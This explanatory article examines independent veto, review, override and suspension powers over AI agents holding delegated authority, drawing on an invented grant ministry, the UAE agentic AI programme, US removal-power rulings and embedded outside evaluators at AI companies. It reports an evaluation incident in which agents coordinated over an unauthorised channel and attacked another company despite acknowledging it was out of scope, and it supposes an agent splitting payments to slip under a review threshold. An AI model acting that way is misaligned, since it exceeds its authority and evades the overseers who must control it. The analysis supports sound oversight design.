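# Independent veto and review points over AI systems with broad delegated authority

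## What it means to give an AI system broad authority

Governments and companies have begun to hand whole areas of work to AI systems, which decide and act under a standing permission without a person approving each step. An AI system that plans and carries out actions in this way is called an *AI agent*. Independent veto and review points let someone outside the agent's chain of command refuse, review, override or suspend what it does. States have long subjected their own officials to similar checks by judges and auditors, among others.

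### Delegation and the principal-agent problem

In delegation, one party, the *principal*, permits another to decide or act on its behalf within stated limits. The power given to the delegate is *delegated authority*. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry body that works on digital identity, Bucci and Lu distinguish this authority from capability. Software that holds a bank login can pay anyone, but it has authority to pay only the people its principal meant it to pay. A human clerk usually understands the difference. Bucci and Lu argue that for software the difference exists only where designers have built it in, through access controls and checks at the moment of action. They also distinguish a system that recommends a payment, which influences a decision, from one that makes the payment, which exercises authority.

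*Discretion* is the choice that the limits leave open. A clerk ordered to pay every applicant below a certain income has almost none, but one ordered to fund the projects that will do most for the region has a great deal. Two honest clerks given the second order would often choose different projects.

Economists call the trouble that delegation brings the *principal-agent problem* (they use "agent" for any delegate, human or not). The delegate knows more than the principal about the cases it handles and about its own conduct, and it may pursue something other than what the principal wanted. Either difficulty alone would be manageable, because a principal who saw everything could correct a wayward delegate, and one whose delegate shared all her aims would only have to worry about honest mistakes. With human delegates, principals rely on pay tied to results, inspection, and the threat of dismissal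 or a lawsuit. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so its principal has to rely mostly on inspection.

An AI agent's aims can diverge from its principal's even if it has no motives, because somebody has to turn the principal's purpose into an instruction or a training target, and the target is usually a stand-in. If a ministry rewards its agent for keeping appeals low, the agent will score well by refusing applicants who seldom appeal. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reports that legal scholars have started to apply principal-agent theory and the common law on people who act for others to such systems. It also describes the governance of agents as a field with only a handful of researchers.

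The running example is an invented ministry whose AI agent decides 10,000 grant applications a week. The agent reads each application, approves or refuses it, sets the amount and orders the payment. The minister is the principal, though her own authority comes from parliament and the public. The ministry's digital unit is the *operator* because it runs the agent day to day. The agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, which is 200 a week or 10,400 a year. These errors include refusals of people who qualified, who may complain, and awards to people who did not, who mostly keep quiet.

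A 2% error rate may well be lower than human caseworkers would achieve, but the minister does not know which 200 decisions are wrong. An official who read 50 randomly chosen files a week would find one error on average, and would find none in more than a third of weeks (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

### What makes authority broad

Authority is broad or narrow by degrees, and five features matter most.

The range of an agent's tasks is the easiest part of its authority to see. One specialist can learn the rules for an agent that only renews one kind of licence. If the agent also awards grants, chases debts and answers complaints, it works under many sets of rules, and few people will be competent to check all of its work.

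Vague instructions widen authority even where the range is small, because they enlarge discretion. They also make it less clear what counts as an error. In the ministry, an award to someone above the income limit is plainly an error, but whether an award to a mediocre project is one depends on a judgement that nobody wrote down.

Duration matters because circumstances change while the permission stands. Bucci and Lu point out that software which checks its authority only at the start of a session may keep acting after the principal has withdrawn that authority. They add that some overlap is unavoidable because a principal can revoke a permission while the agent is using it, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether actions already under way may finish.

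How much a late correction helps depends on how large the effects are and how easily they can be reversed. The ministry can pay a wrongly refused applicant a month later, though the delay does the applicant some harm, but it will struggle to recover money that a wrongly approved applicant has already spent. Small effects also add up. If the average award is 1,000 euros, 100 mistaken awards a week would cost 100,000 euros a week.

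Finally, an agent may have the power to direct other agents. The ministry's agent might pass bank details to a fraud-checking agent, which queries a third system run by a contractor. Bucci and Lu describe *attenuation* as good practice, meaning that each delegate passes on less authority than it holds. They warn that systems often pass on only some of the conditions attached to a delegation, so a system at the end of the chain may act on a permission whose limits it never received.

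These features can offset one another. An agent with vague instructions does little damage if it produces only drafts, but one that makes only irrevocable payments can do a great deal even when its instructions are precise.

### How far governments have gone

The United Arab Emirates probably has the most ambitious public plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". In the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described AI models that can run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change and their speed in carrying it out.

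Progress since then has been more modest than that wording suggests. In May the Cabinet had each ministry form a team, led by its minister, to carry out the conversion. The same teams set the targets and indicators for judging it, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Neither announcement names a body outside the executive with power to refuse or halt what an agent does. Later in May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as aids to staff. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", for example, and the customer service agent gives employees faster access to information.

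The first phase, which consisted of training, assessing government services and choosing priorities, was over by September, with implementation still to come, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, which cited the state news agency WAM. The Cabinet also has an AI adviser, a set of 32 assistants that analyse policies and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). It holds no delegated authority. An official at an August workshop described the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

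In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the roll-out of Mira, an agent through which the public will use government services from March 2027. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the 50% target now refers to "models supported by Agentic AI", which is looser than April's wording. The new wording fits an early outside assessment by Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company. He told Computer Weekly for *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, but that trust, governance and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The plan is therefore good evidence of what the government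 intends and what it rewards its ministers for, but weak evidence that agents already make half of government decisions.

Smaller systems are further along. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI takes requests for income certificates through a chat window and delivers the documents. Both are live, according to World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer, who spoke at a webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She also rated how well existing infrastructure can answer the questions a public service should ask before it lets an agent act. She rated it well for confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, but only partly adequate for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. She said the means of confirming that a specific action falls within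 the agent's authority are still "to be built".

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Aranda and Sugimoto. The OECD uses "agentic AI" mainly for several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal human supervision. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, made up of officials from several governments, adopted that definition in September in its introductory paper, *Governing with agentic AI*. The group's members wrote that capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements that would keep such systems safe.

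Practice inside organisations is more cautious than the definition suggests. Hickok, Iida and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, companies and public bodies for another OECD report that month. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none had deployed agents with unlimited autonomy, and they usually fixed the task's scope and required a person to approve irreversible steps such as making payments or deleting data. The researchers had approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese. Organisations with loose controls had little reason to volunteer, so the finding describes careful adopters better than the field as a whole. The invented ministry's agent orders payments on its own, which goes further than the usual arrangement in these organisations.

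Public controls over government AI in general remain limited. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) found that 14 of 36 member countries require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 audit systems afterwards. Thirty have an oversight or advisory body for AI, but these bodies mostly write guidance, and fewer audit or enforce. The figures on controls cover 2023 and 2024, before most governments had AI agents, and exclude Germany and the United States.

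### Why training and the operator's supervision are not independent checks

In almost every deployment, the developer has already trained the model to behave well, and the operator watches it. Both safeguards are worth having. If better training halved the ministry's error rate, 100 fewer applicants a week would get a wrong decision, and no outside reviewer is likely to match that at the same price. But training changes only how the delegate behaves, and gives nobody else the power to stop a particular act. The principal also has to take its success largely on trust, because the evidence comes from tests that the developer or the operator designed.

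An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's ability to identify a limit cannot replace a control that the model is unable to bypass. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the AI company OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated over an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that some of the agents acknowledged in messages that their conduct was out of scope or harmful but carried on. The setting was unusual, with some safeguards off or ineffective and some tasks encouraging the agents to look for another route, so the incident does not indicate how often a grant-deciding agent would misbehave.

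The operator's supervision has a different weakness, because the operator checks the agent against the same assumptions it used to set the agent up. Suppose that ministry rules bar anyone who holds a current grant, and that the digital unit set up the agent to treat "current" as "awarded this year". The agent now refuses 100 people a week whose grants were awarded this year but have already ended. The unit uses the same definition to mark its test cases, so it counts those refusals as correct and reports an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. Retraining the agent on those cases would make it apply the mistake more consistently.

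Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a system's designers exercise most of the discretion when they choose its objective, data and trade-offs, so an official who later approves individual outputs sees the effects of those choices but not the choices themselves. He adds that many bad outcomes come from systems that work exactly as designed.

Incentives have the same effect. A UAE minister whose performance review depends on speed of adoption also leads the team that chooses the indicators of success. Some of the firms that supply FedAI will also train the staff who use it. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle among the platform's partners, and *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (WAM, 2026) lists them among the trainers. This does not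 imply bad faith, since suppliers know their products best and an operator has its own reasons to avoid a scandal. But an official who halts an agent will slow the programme by which her superiors judge her.

In three failures of older automated systems, the decisive judgement came from people outside the agency that ran the system. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister who call the UAE plan reckless, cite all three. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts between 2015 and 2019, and a Royal Commission later found it "neither fair nor legal". In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms cut the home care of severely disabled people by 20 to 50%, and only court orders halted the systems. These programs were simpler than today's agents, and the two writers chose them because they failed, so the cases cannot show how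 often operators catch their own mistakes in time.

Being outside is not sufficient either, because Santoro's argument applies to any reviewer who sees only results. A judge who received only the ministry's weekly list of approvals and refusals would have no obligations to the digital unit, but would still have no way to notice the misread rule.

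## Veto, review, override and suspension

An outsider who notices that the ministry's agent has misread the rule on current grants still needs a power to act on it. The agent wrongly refuses 100 people a week because of the misreading, and what happens to them depends on which power the outsider holds.

### The four powers

A *veto* is the power to stop a proposed act from taking effect, without choosing what replaces it. An overseer with a veto could block the 100 refusals, but that would not award the applicants their grants. In Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the "power of rejecting", which the tribunes of ancient Rome held, from the "power of resolving", which means issuing orders or amending other people's. He added that when someone with a power of rejecting approves something, she only declares that she will not reject it. By that reasoning, an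 official who must click "approve" before an agent can pay holds only a veto.

*Override* is the power to replace the agent's decision with another. An overseer with this power could turn the refusals into awards and set the amounts. She would also become responsible for choosing well. Researchers have run experiments on how much discretion to give such an overseer. In American politics, "override" also means Congress's power to enact a bill over the President's veto. Calling that power "reversal" would help avoid confusion.

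*Review* is the examination of an act against a standard, before or after it takes effect. A review can be binding without being an override. For example, when the Court of Justice of the European Union declares an act of an EU body void, Article 266 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires that body to take the measures needed to comply, but the body itself makes the new decision. At the ministry, a reviewer with this power could send the 100 refusals back, and the digital unit would have to decide them again using the correct reading of "current". The unit might still refuse some for other reasons.

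*Suspension* is the power to halt the agent itself or a class of its actions, rather than a single decision. For example, an overseer could halt every refusal that rests on a current grant until the digital unit corrected the definition, and let the agent carry on with the rest. A court's *interim stay* is an order that stops something from taking effect while the court considers the case. It is a temporary veto if it covers one payment and a suspension if it covers a whole programme, as when courts halted the home-care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho.

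Montesquieu opposed giving a legislature the power to halt the executive, although he wanted it to examine how ministers had carried out its laws. He argued that executive action has natural limits and is mostly momentary, and that the Roman tribunes did "infinite mischief" when they blocked it. The US Supreme Court ended Congress's veto over executive decisions in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, for different reasons. Halting the ministry's agent for a week would do the kind of harm Montesquieu feared, because it would delay 9,800 sound decisions to stop 200 bad ones. But an agent with a standing permission has no natural stopping point, so it would keep misreading the rule every week until someone stopped it.

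Unlike the four powers, advice, audit and warning leave the operator legally free to carry on as before. They can still matter a great deal, since a published audit may embarrass a minister into acting, and an overseer with binding powers often needs somebody else's warning to know where to look. An auditor may examine the same files as a reviewer and reach the same conclusion, but nobody would have to act on her finding, so she could not get any of the 100 applicants a new decision.

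### What makes a power strong or weak

Two overseers who both hold a "veto" can have very unequal power. Their power depends largely on when they may use the veto, how much of an act it covers, on what grounds they may refuse, who can reverse their decisions and what happens if they do not respond.

The US President considers a bill before it becomes law, while a court usually considers an act that already has effects. Some rules bar an act until an overseer has finished reviewing it. For example, EU countries may not pay out a state subsidy until the European Commission has made a final decision on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that even a court judgment ordering Romania to compensate investors breached this ban, because the Commission's decision was still the subject of proceedings.

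A power may cover a whole act or only part of it, and a veto over parts can turn into an override. Many US governors have a *line-item veto*, which lets them strike individual items from a spending bill and sign the rest. In most states they can only remove or reduce amounts, according to AP's *Wisconsin governor can lock in 400-year school funding increase using a veto* (2025). Wisconsin's governor may also strike words, digits and punctuation. In 2023 the state's legislators raised a limit on school revenue for two years, ending with "2024-25". Governor Tony Evers struck the "20" and the hyphen, which left "2425" and extended the increase by 400 years.

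The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld this in *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025). *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) explains that the state constitution forbids governors to create new words by striking letters, but that the court found no such ban on creating new numbers by striking digits. Voters narrowed the power in November 2026, with 50.7% in favour (Isthmus, *2-1 count on constitutional referendums*, 2026). The amendment bars governors from using the partial veto to create, increase or authorise a tax or fee, according to the ballot question reproduced in FOX6's *Wisconsin election results*. Governors may still strike digits for other purposes.

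A 1996 statute gave the President a much milder power, to cancel particular spending items and tax benefits in bills he had already signed. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down because the President had in effect amended two statutes by repealing parts of them. Justice Scalia disagreed, arguing that Congress could just as well have let the President decide whether to spend the money in the first place. The majority's worry about law-making also applies to any other decision with several parts. Suppose the ministry's agent awards 5,000 euros "on receipt of invoices" and a reviewer strikes the condition. The applicant now has an unconditional grant, which neither the agent nor the minister chose. To remain a veto, a partial veto must be limited to removing items that are independent of the rest, such as one award from a batch.

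The permitted grounds for objection also limit a reviewer's power. A President may object to a bill for any reason, though he must send his objections to Congress, while a court normally needs a breach of law to intervene. A ministry reviewer who may only check lawfulness could reject the misreading of "current" but not an award to a mediocre project, since no rule forbids one. If she could also judge merit, she might catch more bad awards, but she would sometimes replace the agent's defensible choice with her own.

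Overseers can also lose a power when somebody restructures an action so that the power no longer covers it. Wisconsin's partial veto covers only bills that appropriate money. In a second case from 2025, the state's Supreme Court held unanimously that Evers could not use it on a literacy bill, because the bill appropriated no money. Legislators had earmarked 50 million dollars for literacy in a different bill. McCarthy concludes that they can shield a programme from the partial veto by putting its funding elsewhere. Similarly, if a ministry reviewer could veto only awards above 10,000 euros, the agent or its operator could avoid her veto by paying 18,000 euros in two instalments. An agent trained to finish cases quickly might come to favour instalments because they go through sooner, even if nobody intended to avoid review.

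The power to overrule an overseer matters as much as the overseer's own power. An *absolute veto* is final. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, had one until 1911 and still has one over bills that would extend a parliament's life, according to the UK Parliament. Over most other bills it has a *suspensive veto*, which only delays them. Despite the name, this is not a suspension in the sense used above. The elected House of Commons can pass the same bill in two successive sessions and then send it for royal assent without the Lords' agreement. This takes at least 13 months, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. Governments have used the procedure for only seven bills, but the Institute notes that its existence gives the Lords little reason to defeat a government bill.

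The procedure requires a minimum period between the two attempts, and it allows changes to the bill only to account for the time that has passed or to include the Lords' own amendments. Both conditions would matter even more for an AI agent. Without the delay, an agent could resubmit a blocked decision a second later. If it could also change the wording freely, it could keep trying until one version got through.

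The US President's veto lies between these two, because two thirds of each house of Congress can reverse it. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended this weaker power because he thought presidents would actually use it. He expected them to veto too rarely out of timidity, and pointed out that even the British king had not used his absolute veto for a considerable time. A president afraid to defeat a law alone might still return it for reconsideration, since the legislators who agreed with him would share the responsibility. Hamilton was campaigning for the constitution and could only predict how presidents would behave, but he had a precedent in New York, where a council of the governor and judges had freely used a similar power.

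If he was right, an official at the ministry would refuse more payments when the minister could reverse her decisions than when they were final. Her power would then depend on who could reverse them. If the digital unit could do so without giving reasons, she could in practice only advise it.

### When the overseer does not respond

Every veto needs a *default on silence*, a rule for what happens when the overseer does not respond. Under Article 1, Section 7 of the US Constitution, a bill that the President neither signs nor returns within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law. If Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, the bill dies. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *The Pocket Veto Case* (1929) that the bill dies even when the adjournment only ends a session. The President's silence then blocks the bill more firmly than a stated objection would, because Congress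 can override a veto only when it has a returned bill to vote on.

Inaction by the House of Lords has opposite effects on different kinds of bill. If the Lords do nothing about a money bill for a month, it can become law without their agreement. An ordinary bill fails if they have not finished with it by the end of the session.

A bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales ran out of time in 2026 without the Lords ever voting it down. The Commons had passed it the previous June. Opponents in the Lords then filed more than 1,200 amendments, and Parliament could debate the bill only on Fridays, according to AP's *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026). Supporters of the bill called this obstruction by unelected politicians, while the peers who filed amendments said they were providing necessary scrutiny. Because the bill lapsed when time ran out, obstruction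 and scrutiny had the same effect. *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in September the Commons itself voted 286 to 270 against an attempt to revive the bill.

### Four hard cases at the ministry

The effect of a veto depends partly on what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Suppose an outside reviewer has five days to veto any of the agent's decisions, but can read only 1,000 of the 10,000 she receives each week. If unread decisions take effect, 9,000 go through with about 180 errors among them, and applicants may believe that somebody has checked their files. If unread decisions lapse instead, she blocks about 8,820 sound ones without objecting to any of them. She would then have suspended most of the agent's work, although her formal power is only to veto individual decisions.

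So a veto is not fully defined until someone chooses the default for when the reviewer doesn't answer. The ministry could, like the Lords, use different defaults for different acts. Small awards might proceed after five days without an answer, while large ones would wait for one. Unanswered files could also pass to a second reviewer, though this helps only if that reviewer has time to read them.

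An overseer's right to refuse an award within five days is worth very little if the money leaves as soon as the agent approves the award and cannot be recovered. She could still override the award afterwards, but that would only leave the recipient owing the money.

The remedy is to withhold payment of each award until the period for vetoing it has ended, much as the EU does with state subsidies. If one award in 50 is mistaken, this delays 49 sound awards for each mistaken one. It prevents mistaken payments only if somebody examines the files during the wait. A hold therefore makes most sense for large awards and for recipients who probably could not repay the money.

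**Small, proper decisions can add up to a harmful policy.** The minister has told the agent to fund the projects that will do most for the region. Suppose a city district and a rural district each send 5,000 equally good applications, and the agent approves 55% of the city's and 45% of the rural district's because city applicants write fuller forms. An overseer who opened any single file would find a defensible use of discretion and no ground for a veto. Overriding a few dozen refusals a week would barely change the gap.

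She would probably not even notice it. If she read 25 files from each district, chance would typically shift the difference in approval rates by about 14 percentage points, which is more than the real gap of ten. In the figures for all 10,000 decisions, chance would shift it by only about one point. To deal with such a policy, an overseer needs the complete figures, a standard that applies to the decisions taken together, and the power to send back or suspend a whole class of them. She could use the figures to decide where to ask for an explanation, though they would not be conclusive, since in a real case one district might have better projects.

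Veto, override and suspension do not help when an agent fails to act. Suppose the agent cannot read scanned handwriting and so leaves 100 applications a week undecided. There is nothing to veto because no one has proposed an action, and nothing to override because no one has made a decision. Suspending the agent would leave even more people waiting. The 2% error rate also excludes these applications, because it covers only decisions the agent has made.

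Only a form of review can address this case. Under Article 266, an EU body that has unlawfully failed to act must also take the measures needed to comply with the court's judgment. For similar review at the ministry, the overseer would need a list of applications received as well as a list of decisions, and the power to order someone to decide a neglected case by a set date. The ministry could also treat an application as refused if the agent had not decided it within, say, 30 days. The applicant would then have a refusal to challenge, although many people would not know that they had one.

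### Why "a human can intervene" settles so little

Operators often assure the public that a human can intervene in what their system does, but that could be true under almost any answer to the questions above. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one speaker complained that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

European law is more specific, but it still leaves most of these questions open. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a system the act classes as high-risk must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. These powers of override and suspension are useful, but the article does not require that the overseer see a decision before it takes effect. It also does not specify what happens if the overseer does not respond, or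 who may reverse the overseer's decisions.

The article does make some of these choices for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so it cannot act if they do not respond. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

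The ministry could truthfully claim that a human can intervene under either of these invented arrangements:

| Choice | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| When | After the agent has ordered payment | Before payment |
| Coverage | One decision at a time | One decision, a whole class, or applications left undecided |
| Grounds | Technical faults only | Any breach of the ministry's rules |
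| Silence | The decision stands | The decision waits |
| Reversal | The digital unit, without reasons | A court |

Under arrangement A, an official who discovered the misreading of "current" could not help the 100 applicants, because the software works exactly as the digital unit set it up. Under arrangement B, she could halt those refusals and send them back. But if she could read only 1,000 files a week, this would also leave 9,000 applicants a week waiting for her answer.

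## What makes an overseer independent

An overseer is independent of a person or organisation that can neither stop her from using her powers nor punish her for using them. Under arrangement B, for example, an official at the ministry could halt the wrongful refusals and send them back, but she would probably do so rarely if the head of the digital unit could dismiss her for it.

### How to test for independence

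Calling oversight "independent" does not specify whom the overseer is independent of. At the ministry it could be the operator (the digital unit), the government (the minister and her colleagues) or the developer (the company that trained the model). An inspector on the minister's own staff can criticise the digital unit freely, but she will find it harder to object to a rule the minister likes. An engineer on loan from the developer depends little on the minister, but he will find it hard to report that the model is at fault.

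Most discussions of independence start with who appoints, removes and pays the overseer. Removal usually matters more than appointment, because a minister can dismiss an overseer after seeing how she behaves, instead of having to predict it. Control of her budget can have a similar effect. A minister who cannot dismiss an overseer could still halve her staff, and she might then read 500 files a week instead of 1,000.

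The overseer also needs evidence not selected by the operator. If the digital unit sends the reviewer 500 files a week, all of them awards, she will see none of the 100 refusals that rest on the misreading of "current". If she draws 500 at random from all 10,000 decisions, she will see about five of them. She would also need the ministry's rules to recognise them as wrong.

An overseer's independence also depends on whether she can open an inquiry without being asked. A reviewer who had to wait for complaints would hear almost nothing about mistaken awards. If an overseer's conclusions are not binding, her influence depends largely on whether she can publish them without permission.

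An overseer who does well on all these counts may still come to serve the people she ought to check, which political scientists call *capture*. She may be bribed, but more often she hopes for a job with them, depends on them for information, or has worked with them for so long that she shares their view of what is reasonable. A hostile group can also capture an oversight body by winning control of its appointments. Even a reviewer who has not been captured and has no tie to the agent may make the same mistakes it does.

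### US agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For about ninety years, American law let Congress protect some officials from dismissal by the President. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

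On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The six justices in the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises it by issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

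This matters for AI because the President also heads the departments that use it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which the government classed as high-impact. If Congress created a commission that could veto what those systems do, the commission would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss its members. They might be independent of the company that trained a model, and even of the office that ran it, but not of the President.

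The majority considered this an advantage. It argued that shielding an agency from the President does not shield it from politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. It cited in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. The majority also argued that voters know whom to blame when one person is responsible. Caputo agrees that the ruling makes responsibility easier to trace, though he thinks it sacrifices expertise that the government needs. If a federal AI agent wrongly refused thousands of grants, a President who could have dismissed its overseer would find it harder to deny responsibility.

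But voters can blame a President only for failures they hear about, and the overseer who might tell them would depend on him for her job. Trump's message to the two commissioners shows that disagreeing about priorities can be enough to get an official dismissed. An official who expects the same treatment may decide not to halt a system that the President favours, and this capture would leave no trace because nobody would have to be dismissed.

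The ruling has limits, although only five justices joined the part of the opinion that discusses most of them. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors by five votes to four, according to DLA Piper (2026). Jones Day (2026) describes this exception as narrow and based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI commission would have no such tradition. The Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service adds that the position of *inferior officers*, who are supervised by more senior officials, is also now uncertain.

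Congress could still make a commission harder for a President to use. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, which would stop a commission from acting with too few members, or a supermajority rule, which would usually require at least one minority-party member to agree. These rules might not help an overseer much. Suppose a five-member commission needed three members to act, and the President dismissed three. If federal AI agents needed the commission's approval for each payment, payments would stop. If they could pay unless the commission objected, payments would continue and the commission could no longer object. Whether a President gained anything by dismissing members would therefore depend on whether the commission's silence counted as approval.

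### Overseers attached to Congress or the courts

An overseer avoids the problem if she exercises no executive power. The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". It mentioned investigating and informing as powers that might merely assist Congress.

Lawyers disagree about how far this extends. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reads the opinion as leaving open the possibility that legislative-branch agencies may be exempt from the President's power of dismissal. Sidley Austin's *The End of the Independent Agency* appears to extend this possible exemption to boards that can only investigate and report, such as the Chemical Safety Board, which examines industrial accidents. DLA Piper notes that the dissenting justices listed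 that board among the agencies whose heads the President could now dismiss without cause.

On any of these readings, an American overseer who is not a judge can probably have protection from the President or the power to bind the executive, but not both. An office attached to Congress could have published the ministry's misreading of "current" without fear of dismissal by the head of government, but it could not have ordered the ministry to decide the 100 cases again.

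An office of this sort might still be valuable. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to examine systems that the executive branch wants to use in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation. O'Keefe argues that Congress needs a body "it alone controls" because it would otherwise depend on information from the executive it is trying to check. The office would have separate staffs for the majority and minority parties, plus some shared staff.

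That division is a sensible precaution against capture by one party. When the President's party controls Congress, the majority's staff may not want to embarrass him, but the minority's staff will have strong reason to look for problems. The office's sources of evidence are a more serious weakness. O'Keefe expects the office to run some of its own tests but to rely heavily on evaluations by third parties and by the executive itself. Its staff could question how an agency had designed a test, but they might never learn of a test the agency chose not to run.

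Federal judges are better protected than any of these officials because the President cannot dismiss them. Their orders also bind the executive, but judges have to wait for somebody to bring a case. An applicant who did not know that the ministry's agent had misread a rule would have no reason to sue.

Congress could also give judges expert help. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court described the FTC as an aid to judges when it recommended remedies in competition cases, and *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that exercise no executive power. An office that only advised judges on how an AI agent works seems to meet that condition. The law is less clear about someone a court appoints to enforce its orders against an agency. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* raises the question of whether a President could remove even a court-appointed officer.

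### Evaluators inside AI companies

Private evaluators do not depend on the President for their jobs, but they may depend on the company whose models they examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company "will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

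In October, Anthropic began an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

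The evaluators can look for problems that nobody has pointed out to them and publish what they find, which is a large improvement on judging a company by the documents it chooses to release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The last of those conditions is difficult to meet. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and they can see its systems only as long as Anthropic allows it. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. It had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day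 before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after the review. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, even if neither side intends this.

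Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison leaves out that supervisors work for a regulator, so a bank cannot replace one it dislikes. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected instead to the number of evaluators. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both were reacting to the announcement, since METR had not yet published anything under the new terms. Krell's objection is easier to check, because it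 depends on whether the number of evaluators grows with the company's output.

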